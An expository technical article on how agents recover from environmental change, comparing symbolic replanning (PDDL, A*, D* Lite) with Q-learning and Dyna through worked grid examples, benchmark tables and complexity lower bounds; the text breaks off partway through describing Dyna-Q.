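# Adapting to a changed environment: replanning with a symbolic model versus relearning a value function

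## Planners, value functions and changed environments

Replanning and relearning are two ways for a program to recover when its environment changes. A planner has a model, which is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action, and it searches that model for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. When a door closes, the planner can remove the door from its model and search again. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error guided by a numerical reward, often uses no model. The program stores an estimate of how much reward each situation leads to and uses these estimates to choose its actions. A closed door makes many of the estimates wrong at once, and the program may need a lot of new experience to correct them.

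Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, illustrates the problem with a commuter who takes the same road to work every day. If construction disrupts the road, and the commuter has never tried another or cannot tell the disrupted stretch from the rest, finding a new route depends largely on luck. If instead an intersection that used to take several light cycles starts to clear quickly, a commuter who never reconsiders the route gets no sign of the change and loses time every morning.

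### States, rewards and values

Both kinds of program fit one mathematical description, the Markov decision process. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* a is something the agent can do there. The *transition function* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. The *reward* r is a number the agent receives with each transition. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces a reward for every step of delay. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of γ, including one in which 1 − γ is the probability, at each step, that the episode ends or the environment changes. Balloch notes that the standard theory otherwise assumes that the transition and reward functions stay fixed.

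A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. A *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onward. The version Q(s, a) gives the same total for taking action a first. For the best possible policy, these numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

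The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The value of a state, V(s), is the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available there. An agent with the right Q-values doesn't need to look ahead, since it only has to pick the action with the largest Q-value in its current state.

Q-learning finds those entries without ever storing p. After each real step from s to s′ with reward r, it adjusts one number:

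$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward from the step plus the stored value of the state it led to, minus the stored value of taking the step. The step size α sets how much of the error to correct at once. The table entries converge on the optimal values if the step sizes become small enough and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This can take a long time because the effect of a reward spreads slowly back to earlier states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through an example of a small maze with α = 0.1. Each arrival at the goal changes a single table entry, by 0.1, and the value at the start changes only after further arrivals have updated the states in between.

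### Searching a symbolic model

A map has a start S and a goal G. The short route, S-a-b-c-G, takes four moves. A long route leaves S by another exit and takes eight moves. It is one-way to keep the arithmetic simple. Entering G gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the short route the reward comes with the fourth move, after three discounts, so V(S) = 0.9³ = 0.729. The long route is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478.

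A symbolic model holds the same map as explicit facts and rules that a person or program can edit one at a time. Planning researchers mostly write such models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which separates a *domain*, the rules of the world, from a *problem*, which gives one starting situation and one goal. The rules are operators. One operator is enough for this map:

```
(:action move
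  :parameters   (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (open ?x ?y))
  :effect       (and (at ?y) (not (at ?x))))
```

The move operator takes the agent from x to y if the agent is at x and the way from x to y is open. Afterwards the agent is at y and no longer at x. Everything not listed in the operator stays the same. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains this convention, which keeps operators short. The map is a list of facts such as (open S a) and (open c G), and the goal is (at G).

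A planner starts from the current facts, applies every operator whose preconditions hold, and repeats this on the resulting states until one of them contains the goal. Because the number of states grows rapidly with problem size, most planners use a heuristic, an estimate h(s) of the remaining cost, to decide which state to expand next. A* ranks states by the cost so far plus h, while greedy best-first search ranks them by h alone. This kind of search is closer to reinforcement learning than the different vocabulary suggests. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) treats a classical planning problem as a Markov decision process with deterministic outcomes, a huge state space and a reward only at the goal. A perfect heuristic would then carry the same information as a value function, but a planner also keeps the facts it needs to recompute its estimates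 after the environment changes.

### Closing one door

Now suppose a barrier closes the way from c to G just after the agent has walked from S to c. The planner deletes (open c G) and searches again. The new plan goes back through b and a to S and then along the long route, eleven moves in all.

Give the Q-learner equivalent help by striking its entry for the move from c to G. Let it always take the action with the largest entry, with α = 1, so that each update corrects the whole error, and let it break ties in favour of the old direction of travel. Before the change its table was perfect. The first nine moves go like this:

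| Move | Step | Largest entry on arrival | Old entry for the step | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c → b | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 2 | b → c | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.729 |
| 3 | c → b | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| 4 | b → c | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
| 5 | c → b | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 6 | b → a | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 7 | a → b | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| 8 | b → a | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.590 |
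| 9 | a → b | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.531 |

The 0.810 at c for going back to b is the value of a path that returns to b, comes back to c and enters G through the barrier. The entries at b and c depend on each other, so each visit discounts one of them a little further, and nothing in the table marks both as obsolete. The agent moves back and forth between b and c, then between a and b, then goes back as far as S and returns. It doesn't start down the long route until move 38, and it reaches G on move 45. By then the best entries have fallen exactly to their new true values: 0.478 at S, 0.430 at a, 0.387 at b and 0.349 at c. With ties broken the other way, the agent leaves S for good on move 20, with c still overvalued at 0.531.

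The agent would still walk to c even if the c–G entry were removed while it was at S, because the entries at S, a and b do not refer to the door between c and G.

Network engineers know this behaviour well. Malkin's 1998 specification of RIP Version 2, a protocol internet routers use to share their distances to each destination, works through a link failure in a network of four routers. Two of them keep listing a route to the lost destination through each other, and their distances rise by one per round until they reach 11, the true distance over a surviving link. Malkin calls the pattern "mutual deception" and the general problem "counting to infinity". The arithmetic is the same as in the table, since a stored value of 0.9ᵏ on this map is equivalent to an estimated distance of k + 1 moves. RIP stops the count by treating 16 as infinity. A Q-learner with no long route to fall back on would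 move back and forth indefinitely while its stored values shrank towards zero.

In the example, the learner has the advantage of a correct entry for the long route, which a reward-seeking agent might never have acquired. In Jensen's simulations, an agent that always took the best-looking action learned good values near its usual path but never learned the value of distant states that it rarely or never reached.

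### Noticing, correcting, recomputing

A system recovers in three steps: it detects that something has changed, corrects what it has stored, and recomputes its behaviour from the corrected information. *NovelCraft* (2022), a dataset built on a modified Minecraft-like game, similarly divides the task into detecting, characterising and adapting to novelty.

A planner can notice a change by comparing predictions with outcomes. If the model predicts that the agent will be at G but the sensors place it at c, the mismatch points to one operator and one fact. A Q-learner has only its prediction error, which also appears when outcomes are random or learning is unfinished. Neither gets any signal from parts of the world it does not visit. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) calls a change *dormant* if it does not alter the probability of anything the agent could observe under its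 current policy. For example, a robot whose present task hardly uses one joint gets no evidence that the joint has weakened, however long it continues the task. Only a deliberate test movement can reveal the fault, so the method runs a limited number of such tests before the next task arrives.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) points out that common experimental setups tell the agent when one task ends and the next begins, which a deployed system would have to infer. Recovery times measured in such setups therefore leave out the time the agent would need to notice the change.

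A planner gains most when it corrects its model, but this is also where it can go most wrong. In the example, deleting one fact has the same effect as revising all six remaining entries on the short route. But the move could have failed because the door is locked, the wheels slipped, or the robot was never at c. If the program deletes the wrong fact, the next search returns another plan that fails. The evidence can also be ambiguous in principle. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7. The probability then drops to 0.3, and at the same moment the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so until the agent moves, its observations are distributed exactly as before. The paper describes identifying the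 cause from such data as an open problem.

When the diagnosis is sound, the edit can be very small. The robot system in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) keeps its hand-written domain fixed and adds single preconditions or subgoals while it runs.

A model-free learner has no separate record of the door to correct. Its update rule corrects and recomputes in the same step, one stored value per visit, and its behaviour changes whenever one value overtakes another. A planner recomputes everything in one search. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017), a study of route choice that revisits Edward Tolman's work on cognitive maps, describes model-based updates as global, unlike those of temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning.

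Model-based reinforcement learning is intermediate between replanning with a symbolic model and relearning a value function. It learns its model from experience, so after a change it needs enough new transitions to overwrite the old ones. It then plans with the model or uses it to retrain its policy. Some designs combine elements of both approaches. Dyna updates a Q-table with extra steps simulated by a learned model. The successor representation stores expected future visits to each state separately from the rewards found there, so when a reward changes, the agent only has to multiply the stored visits by the new rewards to update its values.

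### What can change

| Change | What alters in the decision process | Edit to a symbolic model | Sign on the old route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | transitions at one place | delete a fact | a move fails |
| New shortcut | transitions at one place | add a fact | none |
| Altered reward | reward function | change the goal or a cost | the payoff differs on arrival |
| Altered physics or rule | transitions in many states | change an operator or an equation | predictions fail wherever the rule applies |
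| Altered effect of commands | transitions after one or more actions | change the effects of those operators | the affected commands miss their predicted result |
| New object | the set of states, often transitions too | add an object, perhaps new operators | an unfamiliar observation, or none |

Published classifications divide environmental changes differently. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for agents that combine planning and learning, distinguishes between changes to layout, entities, crafting recipes and available actions. *NovGrid* (2022) separates changes to objects from changes to actions, and divides action changes into changed preconditions and changed effects, the two parts of a planning operator. The hierarchy in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) also has levels for the goals of other agents and for events that no agent causes.

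Whether a change counts as new also depends on the agent. *NovelGym* suggests the example of a room whose layout is mirrored. An agent that navigates from a stored map would get lost there, while one that steers by laser range readings may carry on as before.

A blocked path interrupts the agent, but when a shortcut opens, the old route still works, so an agent that never leaves that route has no reason to revise anything. This is true of both planners and Q-learners, unless someone tells the planner about the shortcut.

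### When old experience misleads

Machine-learning researchers describe the same trouble as *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it now meets. Wibowo and colleagues make this precise for reinforcement learning by factoring one step of interaction, with o for what the agent observes:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

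A shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one of these factors: the starting state, the observation, the way the system executes its policy, the transitions or the reward. Moving obstacles count as a shift only if the rule for their movement changes, however different each moment looks.

A change in the environment harms a learned policy in two ways. Stored outcomes become wrong because the same action in the same state now leads elsewhere, and the agent ends up in states that its training rarely covered, where its estimates were already poor. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt from a record of past interaction, notes that a trajectory that was optimal before a reward switch can mislead an agent afterwards, especially one that learned to imitate high-scoring histories. Many deep learners also keep a replay buffer, a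 store of past experience for training, which still supplies examples from the old environment after a change. Training a neural network only on new data avoids this problem but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned before.

A policy that receives no further training can perform much worse when its environment changes. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse published tests of PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy network directly, on a simulated running robot. The policy scored 5,751 under its training conditions, 3,790 with random noise added to its commands, and 901 with noise of the same nominal size added to its observations.

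They also tested learners that keep training after a change. In a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, they trained each learner for 250 episodes, changed one component, and trained for another 150. DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, reached the target in 68.7% of all 400 episodes when nothing changed, 61.6% when the obstacles began to move, 59.4% when the rewards changed and 47.9% when the observations shifted by one cell. These averages understate the drop because most of the episodes came before the change. DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, but they were the most harmful change for PPO. The results therefore suggest that no single figure can describe how slowly learned controllers recover. They don't show whether replanning is faster, because the experiment included no planner.

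### Steps in the world and computation

Recovery requires both experience and computation. *Experience* is the number of steps the agent takes in the real environment, which can involve wear and danger as well as time. *Computation* is the processing between those steps. In the two-route example, the planner took 11 moves after the door closed and the Q-learner took 45, but the planner also ran a search, while each Q-learning update compared at most two numbers. The search takes very little computation on a map of twelve places, but planning can take far more on other problems. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) notes that fragments of PDDL planning range from EXPSPACE-hard, meaning the memory required can grow exponentially with problem size, to undecidable, meaning no algorithm is sure to answer every case.

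Jensen measured both learning episodes and computing time on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent that learned a model and searched it at every decision needed fewer episodes than a Q-learner to behave well, but far more clock time per episode. In a related test, Jensen moved the goal to another corner after 40 episodes and put a small penalty on the old goal. The model-based agent adapted rapidly, while an agent with ordinary learned state values did not. However, Jensen wrote the new rewards into the model-based agent directly, so the result shows how quickly a correct model yields new behaviour but excludes the experience an agent would need to discover the new rewards itself.

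A planner can save computation by reusing its earlier work, but how safe this is depends on the change. After a blockage, the old distances to the goal are either still correct or too short. A* can use them as its heuristic and still find the shortest route, because its guarantee requires only that the heuristic never overestimate the distance. After a shortcut opens, some old distances may be too long, so A* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest route.

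Learners can instead use more computation to reduce the experience they need. Dyna's extra updates do this, and so does retraining in a simulator, where a million steps may require only machine time. But the simulator is itself a model, so someone must first notice the closed door and add it to the simulation.

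## Replanning a robot's route around an obstacle

A robot crossing unmapped ground may have to correct its map many times as it travels. It could run a new A* search after every correction, but on large terrains it might have to stand still for up to several minutes while it plans (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002, *D\* Lite*). Anthony Stentz introduced D*, short for "dynamic A*", in 1994 to avoid most of this repeated work. D* Lite moves a robot the same way as D* but uses a simpler algorithm. Koenig and Likhachev derived it from their Lifelong Planning A* (LPA*), which repairs a shortest path between two fixed points when the costs between them change. Other teams have used these algorithms on a Mars rover and on the winning entry in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, according to *Fast Replanning*, a project page by Koenig's research group, IDM Lab.

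### Treating unknown ground as free

The robot has to choose a route before it has seen most of the terrain. It treats every unknown cell as free, which roboticists call the free-space assumption, and plans a shortest path to the goal. It then sets off, and when it senses that a neighbouring cell is blocked, it adds the obstacle to its map and plans again.

The procedure always ends if the obstacles stay where they are. *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2005) explains that the robot either follows its current path to the goal or learns that some connection on the map does not exist, which it can learn only once for each connection. If no path remains, the search reports this. Assuming that unknown terrain is open can still lead to many extra moves, since a promising corridor may turn out to be closed at the far end.

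D* Lite treats a newly closed door the same way as a wall the robot had never seen. In both cases, the cost of a move on the map rises from 1 to infinity. Costs can also fall, and they can change anywhere on the map. But a cell the robot has marked as blocked stays marked until a sensor or a person supplies better information.

Any planner that follows this rule and breaks ties the same way sends the robot along the same path. D* Lite and repeated A* therefore differ only in computation, and the robot needs the same experience with either.

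### Two estimates for each cell

D* Lite searches backwards from the goal towards the robot. For each cell s, it stores g(s), an estimate of the distance from s to the goal. Because the goal is fixed, distances to it stay valid as the robot moves, whereas distances from the robot would change with every step.

The algorithm also keeps a second estimate, called rhs for "right-hand side", which looks one move ahead:

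$$rhs(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is the goal}\\ \min_{s'}\,[\,c(s,s')+g(s')\,] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s′ ranges over the cells the robot can reach from s in one move, and c(s, s′) is the cost of that move. A cell is *consistent* if g(s) = rhs(s). If every cell is consistent, every g-value is the true distance, and the robot can follow a shortest path by always stepping to the neighbour with the smallest c(s, s′) + g(s′).

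A change in the map makes some cells inconsistent. A cell is *overconsistent* if g is larger than rhs, which means a shorter way to the goal has appeared. It is *underconsistent* if g is smaller than rhs, which means the route used to calculate the stored distance has become longer or no longer exists.

A priority queue holds exactly the inconsistent cells. Its order depends on a key with two parts:

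$$k(s)=\bigl[\,\min(g(s),rhs(s))+h(s_{\text{robot}},s)+k_m\,;\ \min(g(s),rhs(s))\,\bigr]$$

D* Lite orders the cells in its queue by a two-part key, comparing the first parts and using the second to break ties. The first part estimates the length of a route from the robot through a cell s to the goal, using a heuristic h that never overestimates the distance from the robot to s. Cells far off to the side get large keys and may never reach the front of the queue.

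The number k_m corrects for the robot's movement. When the robot moves a distance d, the heuristic of each waiting cell can fall by at most d. Subtracting d from every key in a long queue would be slow, so D* Lite adds d to the keys of cells that enter later, which has the same effect on the order. Some waiting keys may then be too small, so the algorithm recomputes each key when its cell reaches the front of the queue and puts the cell back if the key has grown.

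Processing the cell at the front, which Koenig and Likhachev call expanding it, takes one of two forms:

- For an overconsistent cell, D* Lite lowers g to rhs and recomputes the rhs-values of the neighbours.
- For an underconsistent cell, it sets g to infinity and recomputes the rhs-values of the neighbours and of the cell itself.

Any cell that becomes inconsistent as a result joins the queue. The search stops once the robot's cell is not underconsistent and no queued cell has a smaller key than it does.

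### One blocked cell on a small grid

Take a grid with three rows and six columns, on which the robot can move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1. It starts at A2, the goal is F2, and all cells appear to be free. Set the heuristic to zero, so that k_m is also zero and both parts of a key equal min(g, rhs). The first search spreads outwards from the goal and leaves these distances:

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | F |
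|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (5) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (5) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | – | (5) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The three cells with a number in brackets are still in the queue, each with an rhs-value of 5 and an infinite g-value. The search expanded 13 cells and never reached the two corner cells in column A.

The robot moves to B2 and then to C2, where it sees that D2 is blocked. The neighbours of D2 to the right, above and below have other routes of the same length, so they stay consistent. Only D2 and C2 join the queue:

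| Event | Cell | g | rhs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes | D2 | 2 | ∞ | joins the queue with key 2 |
| Map changes | C2 | 3 | 5 | joins the queue with key 3 |
| Expansion 1 | D2 | 2 → ∞ | ∞ | leaves the queue |
| Expansion 2 | C2 | 3 → ∞ | 5 | waits with key 5; B2 joins with key 4 |
| Expansion 3 | B2 | 4 → ∞ | ∞ | leaves the queue |
| Search stops | C2 | ∞ | 5 | no waiting cell has a key below 5 |

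The robot now steps to C1 or C3, whose distance of 4 was already correct, and reaches the goal in five moves. D* Lite expanded three cells. A new search from the goal, also without a heuristic, would have expanded ten.

When D2 closed, three neighbours of C2 (B2, C1 and C3) had a stored distance of 4. But the 4 at B2 was for a path through C2 and D2, so it depended on the route that had just closed. The Q-learner on the two-route map walked back and forth because its entries depended on each other in this way. D* Lite avoids this problem by setting an underconsistent value to infinity before it accepts any replacement. Setting C2 to infinity makes B2 infinite too, so C2's new value of 5 is based only on C1 and C3. If C1 and C3 had been walls, C2 would also have ended up infinite, which is how D* Lite indicates that no known path to the goal remains.

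B2 still has an infinite value when the search ends. Its true distance is now 6, but the robot does not need that distance at C2, so D* Lite does not compute it.

### A planner that stores values

The g-values are effectively a value function. If every move gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the value of a cell is V(s) = −g(s), and the definition of rhs is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. The difference between g and rhs corresponds to the Q-learner's prediction error. Storing a value for each state therefore does not by itself make an agent slow to adapt.

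D* Lite is fast because it keeps track of which values a change invalidates. To recompute rhs for a cell, it uses the map to look up the cell's neighbours and the costs of reaching them. It can therefore correct B2 while the robot is on C2. A Q-learner, which has no map, corrects only the entry for the action it has just tried.

Koenig and Likhachev prove that a single search expands each cell at most twice, once when it is underconsistent and once when it is overconsistent. They also prove that the search never expands a cell whose g-value was already correct when the search began. In an example from their 2005 paper, the first unexpected obstacle changes the goal distances of only about 15 percent of the cells, and most of those cells are irrelevant to the robot's new route.

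### Comparisons with A* and D*

The 2002 paper tested D* Lite on random terrains from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 cells, with 50 terrains of each size and between 10 and 40 percent of the cells blocked. At the extreme, repeated A* expanded more than seven times as many cells as D* Lite, and the gap tended to grow with terrain size. The original D* also needed more cell expansions, memory accesses and queue operations than D* Lite.

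The 2005 experiments used larger grids of 129 by 129 cells and a stronger set of competitors. In one set, each cell had a 40 percent chance of being blocked. In the other, fractal terrain made every cell passable at a cost between 5 and 14, and the robot assumed a cost of 5 until it came close enough to see the true one. The figures are totals for a whole journey, averaged over 500 runs on a 1.9 GHz computer:

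| Method | Random obstacles, ms | Cells expanded | Fractal terrain, ms | Cells expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 302.30 | 845,433 | 194.13 | 543,408 |
| A* from the goal | 10.55 | 17,096 | 5.49 | 8,680 |
| A* from the robot | 7.29 | 8,722 | 4.78 | 5,459 |
| Incremental search without a heuristic | 6.41 | 13,962 | 6.26 | 13,931 |
| D* | 4.28 | 2,138 | 1.18 | 596 |
| D* Lite | 2.82 | 2,856 | 0.97 | 393 |

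The faster version of A* took about 2.6 times as much computing time as D* Lite among random obstacles and about 4.9 times as much on fractal terrain. D* expanded fewer cells than D* Lite among random obstacles, but it rearranged its queue more than twice as often and took longer overall. Each expansion takes longer in D* Lite than in A*, so D* Lite reduces computing time less than it reduces the number of cells expanded.

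The choice of baseline matters a good deal. Earlier comparisons ran A* backwards from the goal, as D* does. A forward search is faster because the robot has discovered obstacles near its own position, while the map around the distant goal still looks empty. In that empty region the heuristic is exact, so A* expands only the cells on the path.

In a comment beside the online abstract of *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, Koenig and Likhachev later noted a second weakness of the comparison. Their A* replanned whenever the robot saw a blocked cell, even one nowhere near its route. If A* replans only when an obstacle lies on the current path, it becomes much faster, and D* Lite loses its advantage on small grids.

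The grid above shows how this can happen. If both algorithms use the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances as their heuristic, the first search runs straight along row 2 and expands only five cells, so it leaves almost no information about the rows on either side. After the blockage, D* Lite expands eleven cells, three of them to clear out old values. A new A* search from the goal expands at most ten, and fewer if it breaks ties well. Reusing the earlier search saves work only where that search has already covered the cells the new route needs.

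The position of the change also matters. Koenig, Likhachev and Furcy (2004), in *Lifelong Planning A\**, found a potential advantage for their method when the problem changes only slightly and the changes are close to the goal of the search. D* Lite searches towards the robot, so these are changes near the robot, where on-board sensors find most obstacles. A blockage beside the robot's destination can alter nearly every distance on the map, and D* Lite may then expand many cells twice, while A* would expand each once.

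### The cost of a small change at worst

One obstacle to finding an algorithm that handles every small change quickly is that a single change can alter the best action in almost every state. Writing out the new policy then takes time proportional to the number of states, whatever the method.

An algorithm could avoid this by updating only the numbers it is asked for. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, therefore ask for much less than a full policy. They consider a decision process with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An adversary repeatedly changes the process, each time taking one action in one state and moving probability from one possible next state to another. After each change, the algorithm only has to report the best achievable total reward from the starting state, within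 some margin of error.

They proved that if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can do this in much less than S × A × H steps per change, averaged over a long sequence of changes. In symbols, the average time per change is at least (SAH)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the process grows. The bound holds even if the algorithm only has to distinguish a process whose best total reached H/4 at some point from one whose best total never exceeded H/100.

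SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with at most k variables each. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. SETH states that for large k, no algorithm does substantially better. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

The proof turns a question about sets into a changing decision process. Given n sets B₁, …, Bₙ and n sets C₁, …, Cₙ, all drawn from a small universe of m elements, the task is to tell whether some C lies entirely inside some B or every C has only a tiny overlap with every B. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams showed in 2017 that, under SETH, this takes almost n² steps, about as long as comparing every pair.

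Papadimitriou and Peng build a process in which the agent first chooses one of the sets B. The process then picks an element of that set uniformly at random. If the element belongs to the current set C, the agent moves to a state that gives a reward for the rest of the episode. Otherwise it gets no reward. The best choice is the set B with the largest overlap with C, so the size of that overlap can be calculated from the value of the starting state.

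To move on to the next set C, the adversary makes at most 2m changes, each of which redirects the transition of one element. All n sets together take about 2mn changes, which is only slightly more than n because m is very small compared with n. The values reported along the way give the answer to the original question, which should take almost n² steps to find. The average change must therefore take almost n steps to process, and n is roughly the number of states.

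One difficulty remains, because C may be much smaller than B. If C has two elements and lies inside a B with four, the agent succeeds only half the time. The full construction gives the agent more draws, one for each time that C would fit into B. With two draws the chance of success in this example rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In general, if κ is the largest fraction of any B that falls in C, and the agent has L draws, the value of the starting state is

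$$\bigl(1-(1-\kappa)^{L}\bigr)\cdot\frac{H}{2}$$

When some C lies inside some B, κ is 1/L and the value is above H/4. When all overlaps are tiny, the value stays below H/100. The last step spreads the sets over different actions and time steps, which raises the bound from S to S × A × H.

This argument does not depend on learning, because the algorithm receives every change in full without exploring and may store any information it likes. A planner with a perfectly corrected model faces the same task as a learner that updates a value table, and Papadimitriou and Peng extend the bound to algorithms that maintain a nearly optimal policy instead of a value. The bound therefore applies to planners too, but only for processes that include the kind of chance event the proof uses. Every move on D* Lite's grids has only one possible outcome, so the proof's construction does not directly apply to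 them.

Adding an action takes much less computation. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that handles each new action in about H⁵/ε³ steps on average, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the allowed error. The number of states does not appear in this figure. A new action can only raise values, so the algorithm passes an increase on to earlier states only when it exceeds ε/4H. Because no value can exceed H, this can happen only a limited number of times for each state. D* Lite has a similar asymmetry. When a shorter route opens, it only has to pass on the lower distances, but when a route is blocked, it must first clear the values that depended on that route.

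### After the refutation of SETH

In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large n the algorithm beats every bound of the form 2^(cn). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that this refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. SETH implies that hypothesis, so SETH is false as well. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same refutation. Both companies supplied proofs in the formal language Lean, which a computer can check.

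Because the condition "unless SETH is false" is now met, the theorem no longer establishes any lower bound. Updates may still be slow, since, as Computational Complexity notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The new algorithm does not speed up the set problem, because the 2017 result translates formulas into sets but not sets into formulas.

Papadimitriou and Peng's own construction starts from the sets, so it is unaffected. A much faster way of updating values would still solve the set problem in far fewer than n² steps. The bound therefore still holds if the set problem is directly assumed to be hard, but the main argument for that assumption no longer supports it.

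A weaker hypothesis about 3-SAT would not fix this. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) proposes that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time proportional to 2^(nᶜ). But the translation into sets creates a set for every assignment to half of the variables, or about 2^(n/2) sets on each side. For large n, writing them down already takes longer than 2^(nᶜ), so the hypothesis implies nothing about how long it takes to compare them.

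Lower bounds for updating shortest paths in graphs without chance events are no better supported. Researchers had derived them from two further hypotheses: that finding three numbers with sum zero among n integers takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points takes about n³. Alman and Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The improvements are tiny, and somewhat weaker bounds may still be true, but the old proofs no longer support them.

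D* Lite's guarantees and the fast method for adding actions do not depend on any of these hypotheses, so both still hold. Papadimitriou and Peng had interpreted their lower bound as a reason to recompute from scratch when further updates bring little benefit. That is still a sensible rule of thumb, since full recomputation is always possible, but there is currently no proof that a general method cannot do much better.

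### Old plans and new ones

A symbolic planner usually cannot store a number for each state, because 100 true-or-false facts allow 2¹⁰⁰ states. What remains from its earlier work is the old plan, and modifying that plan looks easier than making a new one.

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, show that modifying an old plan is not easier than planning from scratch in the worst case. They study propositional STRIPS planning, a simple formalism whose operators work like the PDDL operator for the two-route map. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nebel and Koehler then give the planner a working plan for a problem that is identical except for one fact in the goal. If a class of planning problems is PSPACE-hard or NP-hard, modifying the old plan is hard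 in the same sense. The same holds if the difference is in the starting situation, as when a door turns out to be closed.

A short argument shows why such a small difference does not help. A planner could start with an empty goal, which the empty plan achieves, then add the facts of the real goal one at a time and modify the plan after each addition. If every modification were easy, this short series of easy steps would solve the original problem, so planning would be easy. The argument does not use SETH and shows only that modifying a plan is as hard as planning from scratch. The new k-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so it does not make NP-hard problems easy.

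Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make replanning harder. Nebel and Koehler construct a class of problems in which a planner can find a new plan in polynomial time, but finding one that retains a required number of old steps is NP-complete, even when the old and new goals differ by only one fact. In general, even computing the largest part of the old plan that can be reused is PSPACE-hard, so the planner would have to solve most of the new problem to find out what it can keep.

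D* Lite avoids this difficulty because it does not try to preserve the old route. It reuses distances that are still correct and takes whichever path is now shortest. The grids it searches are also small enough to store, so the comparison with PSPACE-hard problems is limited.

These are worst-case results, and Nebel and Koehler accept that reuse often saves time in practice. Experiments with stacks of blocks had shown such savings, but a person had chosen the old plan to reuse. A system that chooses from a library must first match the objects in each stored problem to those in the new one, and finding the best match is NP-hard. It is NP-hard even for block problems whose goal consists of several stacks, although a planner can find some plan for them in polynomial time. A robot whose route has just failed avoids this matching problem because it modifies the plan it was already carrying out.

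When the aim is to save computation, Nebel and Koehler recommend using the old plan as a hint and discarding whatever does not fit. When changing course would itself be disruptive, for example because other people or machines have already prepared for the next steps, they recommend keeping as many steps as possible, even though this makes the search harder.

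## Dyna in a maze whose paths change

D* Lite starts with a map and only has to correct it. Dyna agents, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, start without a map, build one as they move, and use it to keep a value function up to date. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested three such agents in mazes where a path closed or opened partway through the experiment.

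### Real steps and simulated steps

Dyna-Q is Q-learning with a learned model. It repeats this loop:

1. Take an action a in the current state s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Update Q(s, a) with the ordinary Q-learning rule.
3. Record in the model that a in s led to s′ with reward r.
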